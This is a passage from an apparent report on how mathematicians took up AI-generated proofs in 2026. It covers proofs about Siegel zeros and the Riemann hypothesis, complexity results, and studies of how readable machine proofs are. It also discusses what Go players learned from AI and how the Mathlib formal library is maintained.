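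Mathematicians who advised OpenAI seem to have expected this, calling the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was confident that people would do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 results if and when the relevant experts understood them. He added that anyone happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas would not need to wait for the experts.

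### A short proof that many people rewrote

The clearest case of mathematicians building on a result from the October release concerns Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions that would lie extremely close to 1. For most of a century, number theorists could show that such zeros must be very rare but could not rule them out, and many theorems about primes had to allow for them.

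A Siegel zero would affect how the primes split into two groups determined by a whole number *d*. A prime is in the first group if *d* leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by that prime, and in the second group otherwise. For *d* = 5, primes ending in 1 or 9 are in the first group (for 11, the square 16 works, because 16 = 11 + 5), and primes ending in 3 or 7 are in the second. The groups should be about equally large in the long run, but a Siegel zero for some large *d* would mean that nearly all the primes over a very long range were in the second group.

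OpenAI's manuscript proved that this never happens, and Granville (2026), in *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"*, gives a sharper and arguably easier version. Give each prime *p* the weight (ln *p*)/*p*, so that all the primes up to *x* weigh about ln *x* in total. Granville shows that the second group weighs at most

½ ln *x* + ¼ ln |*d*|

apart from smaller terms. If *x* is the tenth power of |*d*|, the total weight is 10 ln |*d*| and the second group has at most 5.25 ln |*d*|, or 52.5%.

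The proof uses numbers of the form *u* + *v*√*d*. For *d* = 5 and the prime 3, which is in the second group, the cube of 1 + √5 is 16 + 8√5. Subtracting 1 − √5 leaves 15 + 9√5, and 3 divides both parts. Similarly, for every odd prime *p* in the second group, raising *u* + *v*√*d* to the power *p* gives *u* − *v*√*d* plus a multiple of *p*. Granville uses many such numbers to build a single whole number that all the larger primes in the second group must divide, most of them many times over. That number is not zero, so it must be at least as large as the product of all those prime powers. The sizes of the numbers used to build it also limit how large it can be, and this limits how much the second group can weigh. Granville shows that the number is not zero with an argument much like Stepanov's: if it were zero, a polynomial would have more repeated zeros than its degree permits.

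Banks (2026) remarks in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist* that OpenAI's proof is quite short, and gives a detailed version that is explicit for all large cases. Bryce Kerr and Kevin Barreto offered simpler or more elementary proofs. Ben Green, van Dijk and Paul Pollack developed the argument further, and Terence Tao posted a sketch of it on 19 October. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) also cites a note for which GPT-6 Pro and Claude produced all the mathematics and the text, so not every account shows that a person understood the proof. Most of the other accounts are by number theorists who worked through the proof in their own way.

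Pollack and Granville then used the result to study the first prime that leaves a given remainder when divided by a number *Q*, where the remainder and *Q* have no common factor. For *Q* = 1,000 and remainder 1, that prime is 3,001, since 1,001 and 2,001 are not prime. Yuri Linnik proved in the 1940s that for every *Q* the first such prime is smaller than some fixed power of *Q*, up to a constant factor, but his proof is notoriously hard. Pollack found a way to prove this using the new theorem. Granville combined it with a 2024 argument by Kaisa Matomäki, Jori Merikoski and Joni Teräväinen, and showed that the power 138 is enough when *Q* is large.

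The exponent 138 is a poor result. Other mathematicians had already proved the theorem with 5, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November, allows any power above 2. Granville gives the stronger consequence of that hypothesis beside each of his bounds. He wanted a proof simple enough to explain, because he was preparing to teach analytic number theory the following semester and wanted to share his notes with others teaching it. By the standards above, this is about as strong as early uptake gets, because Granville rewrote a machine's argument, combined it with a method from elsewhere and planned to teach the subject it had changed. Claude helped him with technical details, particularly in an appendix, but he says the ideas came from the literature, two colleagues and himself.

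The day after his sketch appeared, Tao (2026) went further towards understanding for its own sake, proposing in *An experimental AI-math challenge* a joint project on the tenth discriminant, a problem that mathematicians had already solved. There are nine negative values of *d* for which a certain number system has unique factorisation into primes, as the ordinary whole numbers do. By the 1930s mathematicians knew that there could be at most one more, and they ruled it out in the 1950s and 1960s. A tenth value would have behaved much like a Siegel zero, so the old problem is a good place to explore the new arguments. Because the answer is already known, the project can only improve people's understanding of how those arguments work.

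### A stronger theorem with a longer proof

The same release contained a much stronger theorem, that the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin part of that region, whose width shrank towards zero. Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. It also rules out Siegel zeros, so the release contained two proofs that they do not exist, one quite short and the other 199 pages long.

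The long proof attracted a different type of follow-up. Four days after the release, Baiying Liu, who later wrote the long account of Alpöge's proof, moved the boundary slightly to the left. Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, begins with a summary of OpenAI's argument and identifies the numbers its authors could have chosen differently. One of them, *ℓ*, measures the total size of certain auxiliary primes, and the boundary is at

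*B* = 11/12 − *ℓ*/4.

OpenAI's model had set *ℓ* to 1/6, which gives a boundary of 7/8, or 0.875. Raising *ℓ* by 1/10,000 lowers the boundary by 1/40,000, to 0.874975. If *ℓ* is too large, the error terms become too large and the proof fails. Liu then varied two further quantities to reach 0.874957, and proved that no choice of these quantities could do better without a stronger estimate somewhere in the argument. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds such an estimate and lowers the boundary to 0.8748867.

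These improvements are tiny. For the number of primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, moving the boundary from 0.875 to 0.8748867 tightens the error bound by less than 3%. They do show that people could work with a 199-page machine proof within days, at least with AI help. Liu used OpenAI's Codex to search for better bounds and Claude to audit the work. Liu also proved that the choices could not be improved further, which adds to what is known about the method.

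Another follow-up uses the 7/8 theorem but not its proof. The de Bruijn–Newman constant cannot be below 0, and it equals 0 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses the theorem to lower the best upper limit from 0.2. Although OpenAI had also published a Lean version, the paper states the theorem as an assumption, so that the new result would still hold if OpenAI's manuscript turned out to be wrong.

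Six weeks after the release, Alpöge's proof put the boundary at ½ for the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, and the constant at 0. This made the improved bounds for those functions obsolete. The short proof about Siegel zeros also no longer matters as a source of facts, but it is still worth teaching as a simple way to prove some of them.

### Results that experts took on before publication

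Two AI results in theoretical computer science were different, because experts had already worked on them before they became public. The first is about how fast any computer program can solve two standard problems.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The usual methods take about *n*² steps for 3SUM and *n*³ for APSP. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent for either problem, and theorists adopted the hypotheses that none exists. An internal Anthropic model disproved both hypotheses. Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote in an October 2026 note on the write-up that she and Josh Alman had simplified and strengthened the model's proof. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic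 APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

These reductions are far too small to be useful. With a million numbers, *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹² is only about 1% smaller than *n*². Ignoring constant factors, which may well be much worse for the new method, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new exponent to halve the work. For shortest paths, the network would need about 10⁶⁰² points.

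The result still had large consequences, because theorists had built so much on the hypotheses. One paper that Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite shows that if a program can compare two branching structures in truly less than cubic time, then a program can also find shortest paths in truly less than cubic time. Many other papers prove theorems of this form. Now that such a program exists for shortest paths, these theorems remain true but no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard. Theorists can recover weaker versions by assuming, for example, that no method brings the exponent for shortest paths below 2.5. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the theorems that assumed it unconditional.

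Some earlier theorems now imply that faster methods exist. Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proved in 2010 that a truly faster method for shortest paths, or for any of several other problems about networks and tables of numbers, would give a truly faster method for all of them. Each of those problems therefore has a faster method now, and mathematicians could conclude this without studying the new proof.

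The second result concerns minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect the points of a network. Suppose four towns have possible roads A–B costing 1, B–C costing 2, A–C costing 3 and C–D costing 4. The cheapest network uses A–B, B–C and C–D and costs 7, since A–C would only close a loop. Researchers had long wanted a method for finding such networks that takes time proportional to the number of roads and makes no random choices. In 1995 they found one that met the time goal but used random choices, and by 2000 they had one without random choices that missed the time goal by a factor too small to ever matter in practice. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that meets both requirements.

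According to Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the three wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They had verified, simplified and clarified its argument, which makes it easier for other people to learn from. The new method's value depends heavily on what they can learn, since it has almost no practical advantage over the one from 2000.

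These experts were among the first to have the proofs and prepared them for everyone else, so their work isn't strictly uptake. It does make uptake more likely, because other researchers get a paper by people who know the subject, can answer questions and have an interest in the ideas spreading. In October, OpenAI's readers mostly had a manuscript but no author they could ask.

### Importance, readability or an interested expert?

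The quick follow-ups to the results in number theory and computer science all concern problems that specialists already cared about a great deal. A problem's importance clearly affects whether anyone looks at the solution, but it is not essential. Nobody was waiting for the cubes in AlphaEvolve's program, and the five mathematicians noticed them because the program was only about five lines long in the right cases.

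Importance also does not explain how people responded to the two theorems about zeros. The 7/8 theorem was more important, but far more people rewrote the short proof about Siegel zeros. Those who worked on the long proof of the 7/8 theorem adjusted its settings or used its conclusion. This suggests that readability affects what people do with a result once they have decided to look at it, though the short proof also uses more elementary mathematics, which more people know.

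A difficult proof can still spread if enough people want it to, as Alpöge's did after others shortened and explained it. For most theorems nobody will make that effort, so readers depend on the original write-up.

Every case involved an interested expert, but this is partly true by definition, since anyone who publishes a good follow-up is likely to be an expert. The cases differed in whether the experts already had a use for the result. Granville could use the Siegel-zero theorem because Matomäki, Merikoski and Teräväinen had published their argument two years earlier. The proof about shortest paths mattered immediately because of a network of theorems going back more than a decade, and Alpöge's because people had been assuming the Riemann hypothesis for generations. Much of the early uptake therefore depended on work done before the AI result existed.

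The less prominent problems in OpenAI's release have less of this groundwork, but Sauer's experience suggests one way their solutions could find readers. When a model uses somebody's method, that person has a reason to read the solution and already understands part of it. OpenAI could help by telling people when a model uses their methods. Better citations, which Nellore and colleagues are trying to add, would largely serve the same purpose.

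## Can people learn mathematics from proofs that machines write?

People responded differently to OpenAI's short proof about Siegel zeros and its 199-page proof, which suggests that how a machine writes a proof affects what people can learn from it. Some machine proofs are much easier to learn from than others, and a proof that is hard to learn from when it is released can become much easier once others have worked on it.

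### Degrees of readability

Terence Tao ranked the results of 20 November, starting with the unforced Euler proof, which was written for people to read, followed by the Navier–Stokes proof and then the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean. He expected people to need some time to digest the Riemann proof, but pointed out that they could at least ask its human author.

Access to an author can make up for a poor text. When Tristan Buckmaster explained his and Alpöge's September results by phone, Tao called it "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's contributions into an acceptable form, and had to publish earlier than planned.

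Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase by how much of each a human has followed. The bottom step holds proofs that a reader can grasp as a whole. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is higher up, followed by Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and then the September work of Alpöge and Buckmaster. For all of these, somebody still understands why the theorem is true. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is one step further up because, when Gamburd was writing, nobody was known to have read all 166 pages. Above it he puts proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime, which he expects AI to produce before long.

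Tao's list records what people have done with a proof so far, and that can change quickly. Lei and Ren have since explained and simplified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Baiying Liu posted a written proof of the Riemann hypothesis a week after Alpöge released his Lean code. Gamburd's top step is for proofs that people could never follow. It would be hard to show that a particular proof belongs there, because failing to understand it shows only that it is difficult.

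De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof in *After Math*. A logical proof is one that a program can check step by step. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain and use. Until recently, nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding the main ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems can now produce the logical proof alone, leaving people to work out an intelligible one.

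### What training rewards

Gamburd blames the way companies train AI provers. A model attempts many proofs, and training reinforces whatever produced the ones that a proof assistant accepts. This is cheap because no human has to judge the results, but the proof assistant accepts obscure proofs as readily as clear ones. Lean, for example, accepts both the one-line proof about even numbers and the longer one. Training that rewards only acceptance therefore doesn't favor the version that teaches something.

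Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, foresaw this problem in March. Human authors usually indicate which step of a proof is the key one, which steps are routine and whether the argument might work elsewhere. Klowden and Tao call the impression this gives an experienced reader the "smell" of a proof. They warned that a model trained only on formal correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass every check but give little insight. Published papers also mostly leave out the trial and error that led to a proof, so models have few examples of it to learn from.

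Language models learn from human writing as well as from proof checkers, and this may cause a different fault. According to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), referees in the second round of First Proof noticed that AI solutions often explained routine steps in exhausting detail and hurried over the new and interesting ones. Routine steps appear often in the training text, while a new step may not appear at all.

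Developers could reward clarity too, but they would need a way to judge it. Human experts are slow and expensive. Language models can also judge it, but *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which evaluates the quality of AI proofs apart from their correctness, notes that they may favour long answers and their own writing. A model trained on their ratings might learn to write at length. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification, but predicts that AI tools will improve at it considerably.

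AI systems have written some very readable proofs. The one for Erdős problem 1196, about sets in which no number divides another, takes less than a page. Erdős liked to imagine a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman called the AI's argument a "Book Proof". So training an AI for correctness does not always produce obscure proofs, although a proof that short is less likely to be obscure.

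### Reproving Euclid

Human and machine proofs are hard to compare when they prove different theorems. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore asked three models to reprove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook of about 300 BC. Euclid starts from definitions, five postulates about geometry and five "common notions", such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Each proof may use these and any earlier proposition. Li and colleagues took their human baseline from Thomas Heath's English edition, which lists what each proof cites.

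Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved it once. For each proposition, a fresh agent received only the statement and a list of what it could cite, and had to record everything it used. The agents could not look at Euclid's proofs, though these were very probably in the models' training data.

Li and colleagues compared the citation lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If Euclid cites A, B and C, and a model cites B, C, D and E, they share two items out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. The average similarity was about 0.68 between two Opus runs and about 0.37 between an Opus run and Euclid. Comparisons with the other two models showed the same pattern.

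The main difference was that the models built their arguments from the ground up. Euclid mostly cites earlier propositions, but the models went back to definitions, postulates and common notions much more often:

| | Average length in words | Citations of definitions, postulates and common notions | Proofs by a different route from Euclid's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid (Heath's edition) | 314 | 13% | – |
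| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | about 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 48% | 35% |

An AI judge sorted the proofs for the last column, and two human experts checked some of its decisions about the Opus runs. Most of the other proofs followed Euclid's route in varying detail. About 2% of the Opus proofs contained errors at first, and the model redid those proofs until no errors remained.

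When the models did cite propositions, they also cited earlier ones. In the Opus proofs that took a different route from Euclid's, nearly half of the items that only the model cited were results on which Euclid's own citations ultimately depend. The model was often working through material that Euclid handled by citing a theorem he had already proved.

Machine proofs differed more from human ones on more complex propositions. Opus took a different route in 10% of cases where the human proof was shortest and in 69% where it was longest. GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern, but Fable took too few different routes to show a reliable trend. The pattern may arise only because a longer proof offers more possible routes. Even so, machine proofs are least familiar to readers where the mathematics is hardest.

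Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer propositions that were already established, but its citations hardly changed. They suggest that the model lacks one of the motives people have for proving general theorems, which is to save themselves effort later. The agents treated every item on the list alike.

A proof that starts from the definitions can still be a good one. In Proposition 18 of Book V, Euclid proves that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. For example, 2 : 4 equals 3 : 6, so 6 : 4 equals 9 : 6. Euclid argues by contradiction and cites three earlier theorems. The model used none of them and worked directly from his definition of equal ratios. By that definition, *a* : *b* equals *c* : *d* if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* compares with *nb* (greater, equal or less) in the same way as *mc* compares with *nd*.

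The proposition has a short proof from this definition. We need to compare *m*(*a* + *b*) with *nb*. If *n* is no larger than *m*, then *m*(*a* + *b*) is always greater, and the same is true for *c* and *d*. If *n* is larger, we can take *mb* from both sides and compare *ma* with (*n* − *m*)*b*. By the definition, comparing *mc* with (*n* − *m*)*d* gives the same result, which proves the proposition. Euclid's proof also assumes that for any three quantities there is a fourth that completes the proportion, which he never proved.

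Some of the gap between Euclid and the models probably comes from differences in record-keeping. Heath's lists leave out many definitions that the proofs use without citing, while the agents had to record everything. Li and colleagues also had only one human baseline, so they could not measure how much two human authors would differ. They suggest that readers would find the machine style harder because they have to keep track of more distant and more closely connected citations, but they did not ask anyone to read the proofs. Their suggestion is plausible for long proofs, but Proposition 18 seems to be an exception.

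### What readers gain

A reader can follow every step of a proof without learning from it. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) compares several human and machine proofs of the same results. In one pair, the human proof was more compact and made the geometry clearer. In another, the human proof looked neater, but the machine's extra detail made each inference easier to understand. Readers may prefer the machine's version for checking a proof and the human's for remembering it.

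Making a text smoother may not help either. *Mathematics in the age of AI* distinguishes "artificial" friction, such as typos and awkward phrasing, from "natural" friction, which presumably comes from the mathematics itself. Too much polishing by AI can remove both kinds, making a proof easy to read but hard to learn from.

Some direct evidence about learners comes from a study described in *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects. People who saw explanations written by models such as GPT-4 did better on later questions than people who saw only the correct answers. This is an easy test to pass, since almost any sensible explanation should be more useful than none.

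*Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a more demanding comparison with 16 participants. A language model translates a written proof into Lean and links the two versions. Readers can then go through the proof step by step, try their own examples and see which steps depend on which. In the proof about even numbers, for instance, a reader could enter 6 and 10, and the software would find *k* = 3 and *m* = 5. Participants who used these features gave more correct and more detailed answers about a proof than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred their descriptions of the proof.

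Sixteen people are too few to support firm conclusions, and in both studies somebody already knew the right answers. A mathematician studying a new machine proof may have nobody to teach them the answers. But *Explorable Proofs* suggests that formal code can help people learn when software lets them experiment with it, a possibility Lean's critics sometimes overlook.

Even a reader who understands a finished proof misses what its discoverer gained by looking for it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's view that people who search for proofs develop expertise, find new directions and record instructive dead ends. Efficient AI-assisted proofs lose these side benefits and usually omit how anyone reached the result.

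### Missing abstractions

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia and founded a machine-learning company, thinks better writing would not be enough. He argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that an unintelligible proof is not "accretive", meaning it does not add to the body of mathematics even if it is correct.

Bessis's main example is the formal proof of Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem that an AI company, Math Inc., finished before the human team could. It has about 200,000 lines and no intelligible interface, meaning a set of general definitions and theorems that other authors can use without reading everything underneath. Mathlib's editors work hard to provide one, and Bessis points out that no AI system could have formalized the theorem without Mathlib's abstractions.

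An interface lets others reuse the ideas in a proof, as sums of two squares illustrate. A Lean file could multiply out (*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) every time it needed the fact that the product is a sum of two squares. The file would be correct, but later authors would find nothing in it to reuse. If a file instead proved once that the norm of a product of Gaussian integers is the product of their norms, later authors could cite that theorem, and readers could adapt the idea to other numbers.

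Bessis also uses his own work as evidence. He found a theorem in Garside theory, a subject that grew out of the study of braids, and the proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal, but other mathematicians adopted its language, which appears in a 700-page book. He also used one of the definitions to prove a well-known conjecture, and he received much more credit for that proof.

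Human mathematicians often create such definitions because they need them to complete a proof. Bessis quotes Daniel Litt, who assessed the first round of First Proof and noticed that the human authors had often invented useful objects and terms, while the models "usually just plow ahead". A reader of the human solution could therefore learn a new concept as well as the answer.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this argument. In the spring of 2026, Bessis imagined an AI lab producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis as an example of what could go wrong, though he did not expect exactly that. Alpöge's proof was far longer, yet Liu soon turned a shortened version into ordinary prose. The extensions that followed show that the proof became accretive, but only after other people and AI systems had reworked it.

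But Alpöge could describe the main idea, the long chain of theta lifts, in words that specialists already knew, and the tools had definitions that mathematicians had refined over decades. Bessis's argument applies better to a long proof that nobody directed and whose ideas have no names. He accepts that such proofs may still have considerable value, and expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, which Mathlib represents, and an unintelligible one that he calls "Mathslop".

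### Translating proofs back

François Charton, an AI engineer at Axiom, is more optimistic about what people can gain from formal proofs. He told Physics World that autoformalization is "the bridge in both directions". AI can translate a written proof into Lean for a computer to check, or turn a Lean proof into a sketch, a list of lemmas or ordinary prose that people can use. Axiom makes AI for mathematics, so Charton has an interest in this being true, but Liu's paper is a substantial example of what he describes.

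Translating a Lean proof back into prose has two weaknesses. Lean does not check the prose, and a faithful translation can include only what the code contains. If a Lean proof works by multiplying out the squares, so will its translation, and someone still has to think of the Gaussian integers. Charton said in May that theory building was "completely out of reach" for AI and that breakthroughs still depended on mathematicians. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis apparently needed no new theory, so it does not show that he was wrong.

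AI systems can also write expositions, as they did for Rubinstein's guide to Alpöge's proof. *Mathematics in the age of AI* calls their record decidedly mixed. The texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work, or to give the overview a reader needs to decide whether the argument is worth the effort. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* says that people who publish AI-derived results should supply this information themselves, along with connections to other problems and suggestions for future research.

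An AI expositor can rewrite a text for different readers more quickly than a human author can. Thurston had to explain the same proof differently to topologists and to analysts, but a printed paper usually addresses one audience. A model can write a version for each audience and answer questions about it, which restores some of what Thurston valued in conversation. Readers new to the subject may not notice when an answer is wrong, though, so it would help if a specialist had checked the explanation or the model could test its answers in Lean.

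### Looking beyond theorem proving

In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) thinks that mathematicians are too preoccupied with AI's proofs. For Avigad, "AI for mathematics" also includes well-organised formal libraries, programs that search systematically for solutions to logical constraints, and neural networks that find patterns in data or unusual mathematical objects. People can use such tools to explore a subject for themselves. The five mathematicians who found high-dimensional cubes in AlphaEvolve's program learned something this way, without a machine proving anything for them.

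Avigad concedes that these other uses have been far less successful than AI provers. He notes that companies have spent orders of magnitude more on theorem proving. That may explain much of the gap, but nobody knows how well the other uses would have done with the same money.

He also recalls an earlier time when mathematicians could not recognise their subject. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote that a book by Serge Lang had disfigured Siegel's own contributions and made them "unintelligible". Siegel was an outstanding expert on the material, yet he could not recognise it in Lang's abstract style, which later became normal. How much people can learn from a proof therefore depends partly on their training, and students who grow up with machine proofs may find them less strange.

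The comparison is limited because Siegel objected to too much abstraction, whereas the machine proofs of Euclid and the sphere-packing code seem to have too little. Getting used to Lang's style gave students concepts they could apply elsewhere, but getting used to long arguments from first principles might mainly make them more patient.

Avigad makes another point that offers some hope. It is wasteful for a language model to multiply large numbers by talking through every digit, and good symbols and concepts have always made reasoning more efficient. This should hold for machines as well as people, so developers may come to reward useful abstractions for saving computing power, even if nobody rewards clarity. Bessis similarly thinks that any form of mathematics, human or superhuman, has to organise its results into reusable ones. But the concepts that save a machine the most work may not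 be the easiest for people to learn.

### What Go players learned

Players of the board game Go have had strong AI for longer than mathematicians have, so their experience is evidence on this question. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and stronger programs soon followed. These programs recommend moves and estimate the chance of winning, but they do not give reasons that a person could follow.

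In a 2023 study, researchers analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choices. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to break away from traditional strategies and explore.

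Because a program did the scoring, players could have improved their scores by memorising the moves it favoured. The rise in good new moves is better evidence that they learned something more general, though some moves that were new in human games may also have come from a program. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that machines must explain themselves for people to learn from them.

A move is much easier to learn than a theory. A Go player can copy a good move and benefit from it in the next game without knowing why it works. A Go program can also show at once what would happen after any alternative. A theory is a set of definitions and connected results that helps people see which questions to ask, and its value may appear only years later, in problems that nobody had thought of. No program can rate a definition by its chance of winning, as Go programs rate moves. Bessis, and De Toffoli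 and Duede, reject the comparison between mathematics and games for related reasons. Mathematicians develop new concepts and questions, whereas Go has fixed rules and a winner.

Peter Sarnak's test for AI provers starts them with no outside theory. It is named after AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games and gives no explanation that a human could understand. According to Gamburd, Sarnak expects a prover to find elementary consequences of existing theories, much as the chess program Stockfish extends what people know about chess. Mathematicians could learn such consequences one at a time, as Go players learned moves, and the early improvements to OpenAI's 7/8 theorem were little more than this.

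Go players also learned by practising with the programs, trying a move and seeing how the evaluation changed. Reading a finished proof offers little of this practice. A mathematician would get more of it by asking a prover whether a theorem still holds without one of its assumptions, or where the argument fails for a different family of numbers, and trying to predict the answer first.

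## Can a shared library of formal proofs hold a community's knowledge?

When someone finds a useful idea in a machine's proof, other people need to be able to find it and build on it. Lean users share their work through Mathlib, whose maintainers expect more of a theorem than a correct proof. In 2026, AI systems completed two formal proofs that separate groups of people had been writing, partly to improve the shared libraries. Both groups then had to decide whether the machine's code was useful to them.

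### How Mathlib grows

Mathlib became a separate project in 2017, led by Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), 73 people contributed in its first two years, and it grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines under 11 maintainers. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.9 million lines and about 30 maintainers.

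Anyone can propose an addition by submitting a pull request, a set of changes that others can read and comment on before it enters the library. Lean checks the proofs, and programs called linters catch common mistakes and style errors. Anyone may then review the request, and contributors with a record of useful reviews can recommend it to the maintainers, who make the final decision.

By this stage the theorem is known to be true, so reviewers ask whether the author could have stated it more generally, whether other people will find it under its name, and whether its definitions will suit someone who needs them for another purpose. Baanen and colleagues explain that a definition can usually be designed in several ways, some much easier to use than others. Newcomers learn to tell the difference from experienced users' comments on their code. Some of the conversation that Thurston valued therefore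 takes place in pull request comments.

Mathlib's maintainers do not aim to cover all of mathematics. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* advises people to ask whether a mathematics department would teach or study the topic, and whether the maintainers are interested in it. Maintainers who are not interested in a topic may struggle to keep its code working as Lean changes.

### One definition, several forms

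An author could define an even number as one that equals 2 × *k* for some *k*, one that leaves no remainder when divided by 2, or one that equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. The three definitions are equivalent for whole numbers, but they differ in what else they apply to. The first requires multiplication and a number 2, and the second requires a suitable kind of division. Mathlib uses the third, which requires only addition.

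The proof that the sum of two even numbers is even then becomes

(*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*),

which holds wherever people can add things in any order. If we replace each plus sign with a multiplication sign, the same line shows that the product of two squares is a square. For example, 9 × 25 is 15². Mathlib's authors prove the fact about squares, and a tool rewrites it as the fact about even numbers. If they had defined evenness by remainders, they would have had to prove the two facts separately, and someone adding other kinds of objects would have had to start again.

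A poor choice can also slow everyone down. Addition and order on the integers are compatible, because adding the same number to both sides of *a* ≤ *b* keeps it true. Mathlib used to have a single combined definition for all structures like this. Some authors also needed subtraction, some needed an order in which any two items are comparable, and some needed both, so there were soon four combined definitions, and another yes-or-no option would have made eight. When a proof needed a simple fact about addition, Lean searched the combined definitions as well as the plain ones, and a failing search ended only when Lean had tried everything.

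The combined definitions were a reasonable choice at first because they kept theorems short, but they slowed Lean down after the community moved to a new version. Yuyang Zhao replaced them with separate assumptions that the structure has an addition, that it has an order, and that the two are compatible. Theorems now take longer to state, but Lean spends 20% less time on these searches and compiles Mathlib about 6% faster.

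Changes like this can break any code that depends on the old definition. When contributors rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months with a warning attached. Moving the whole library, about a million lines, to Lean 4 took ten months. The move left more than 5,000 notes marking places that needed attention, and about 1,500 remained in 2025.

### Archives that nobody imports

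Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Alpöge's archive for the Riemann hypothesis were each built to prove one theorem. Such an archive can still be checked with the versions of Lean and Mathlib it was written for. But Lean's developers release a new version every month, so unless someone keeps updating the archive, people working with newer versions may be unable to import anything from it.

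In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading formalizers write that a formal artifact "is not worth much if nobody uses it". They are thinking mainly of theorems that nobody doubted, and they make an exception for the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They also argue that a bad formalization is worse than none, because it could discourage others from doing the job properly. The teams working on Fermat's Last Theorem and sphere packing were not discouraged, and both carried on after AI systems had finished. A team that had not yet started, or had no funding, might find it harder to justify the work.

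Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's code with the papers it follows. The proof supposes that *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ has a solution and uses it to write down an equation called a Frey curve,

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ),

which turns out to be impossible. Asher found no mathematical errors, but some intermediate theorems in the code apply only to Frey curves, where the papers prove something more general. This is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone studying other curves of the same kind would have to prove those theorems again.

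Axiom has tried to build a huge library of reusable AI-written code. It is based on the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005 and that now runs to about 7,500 pages. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version with about 16 million lines, which Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes as the largest reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. The code has two parts. Axiom's *Stacks Project in Lean* explains that a person has checked everything in StacksCore against the original text and brought it up to Mathlib's standards, while StacksFrontier holds AI-written code still waiting for that review. Whether the library deserves Axiom's description will depend on how many people import it, and a month after its release is too soon to tell.

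### Dividing work among strangers

Formal libraries let mathematicians cooperate in a new way. Mathematicians usually rely on a colleague's lemma because they know the colleague or because a referee has read the proof. In a Lean project, they can rely on a stranger's lemma because Lean has checked the proof.

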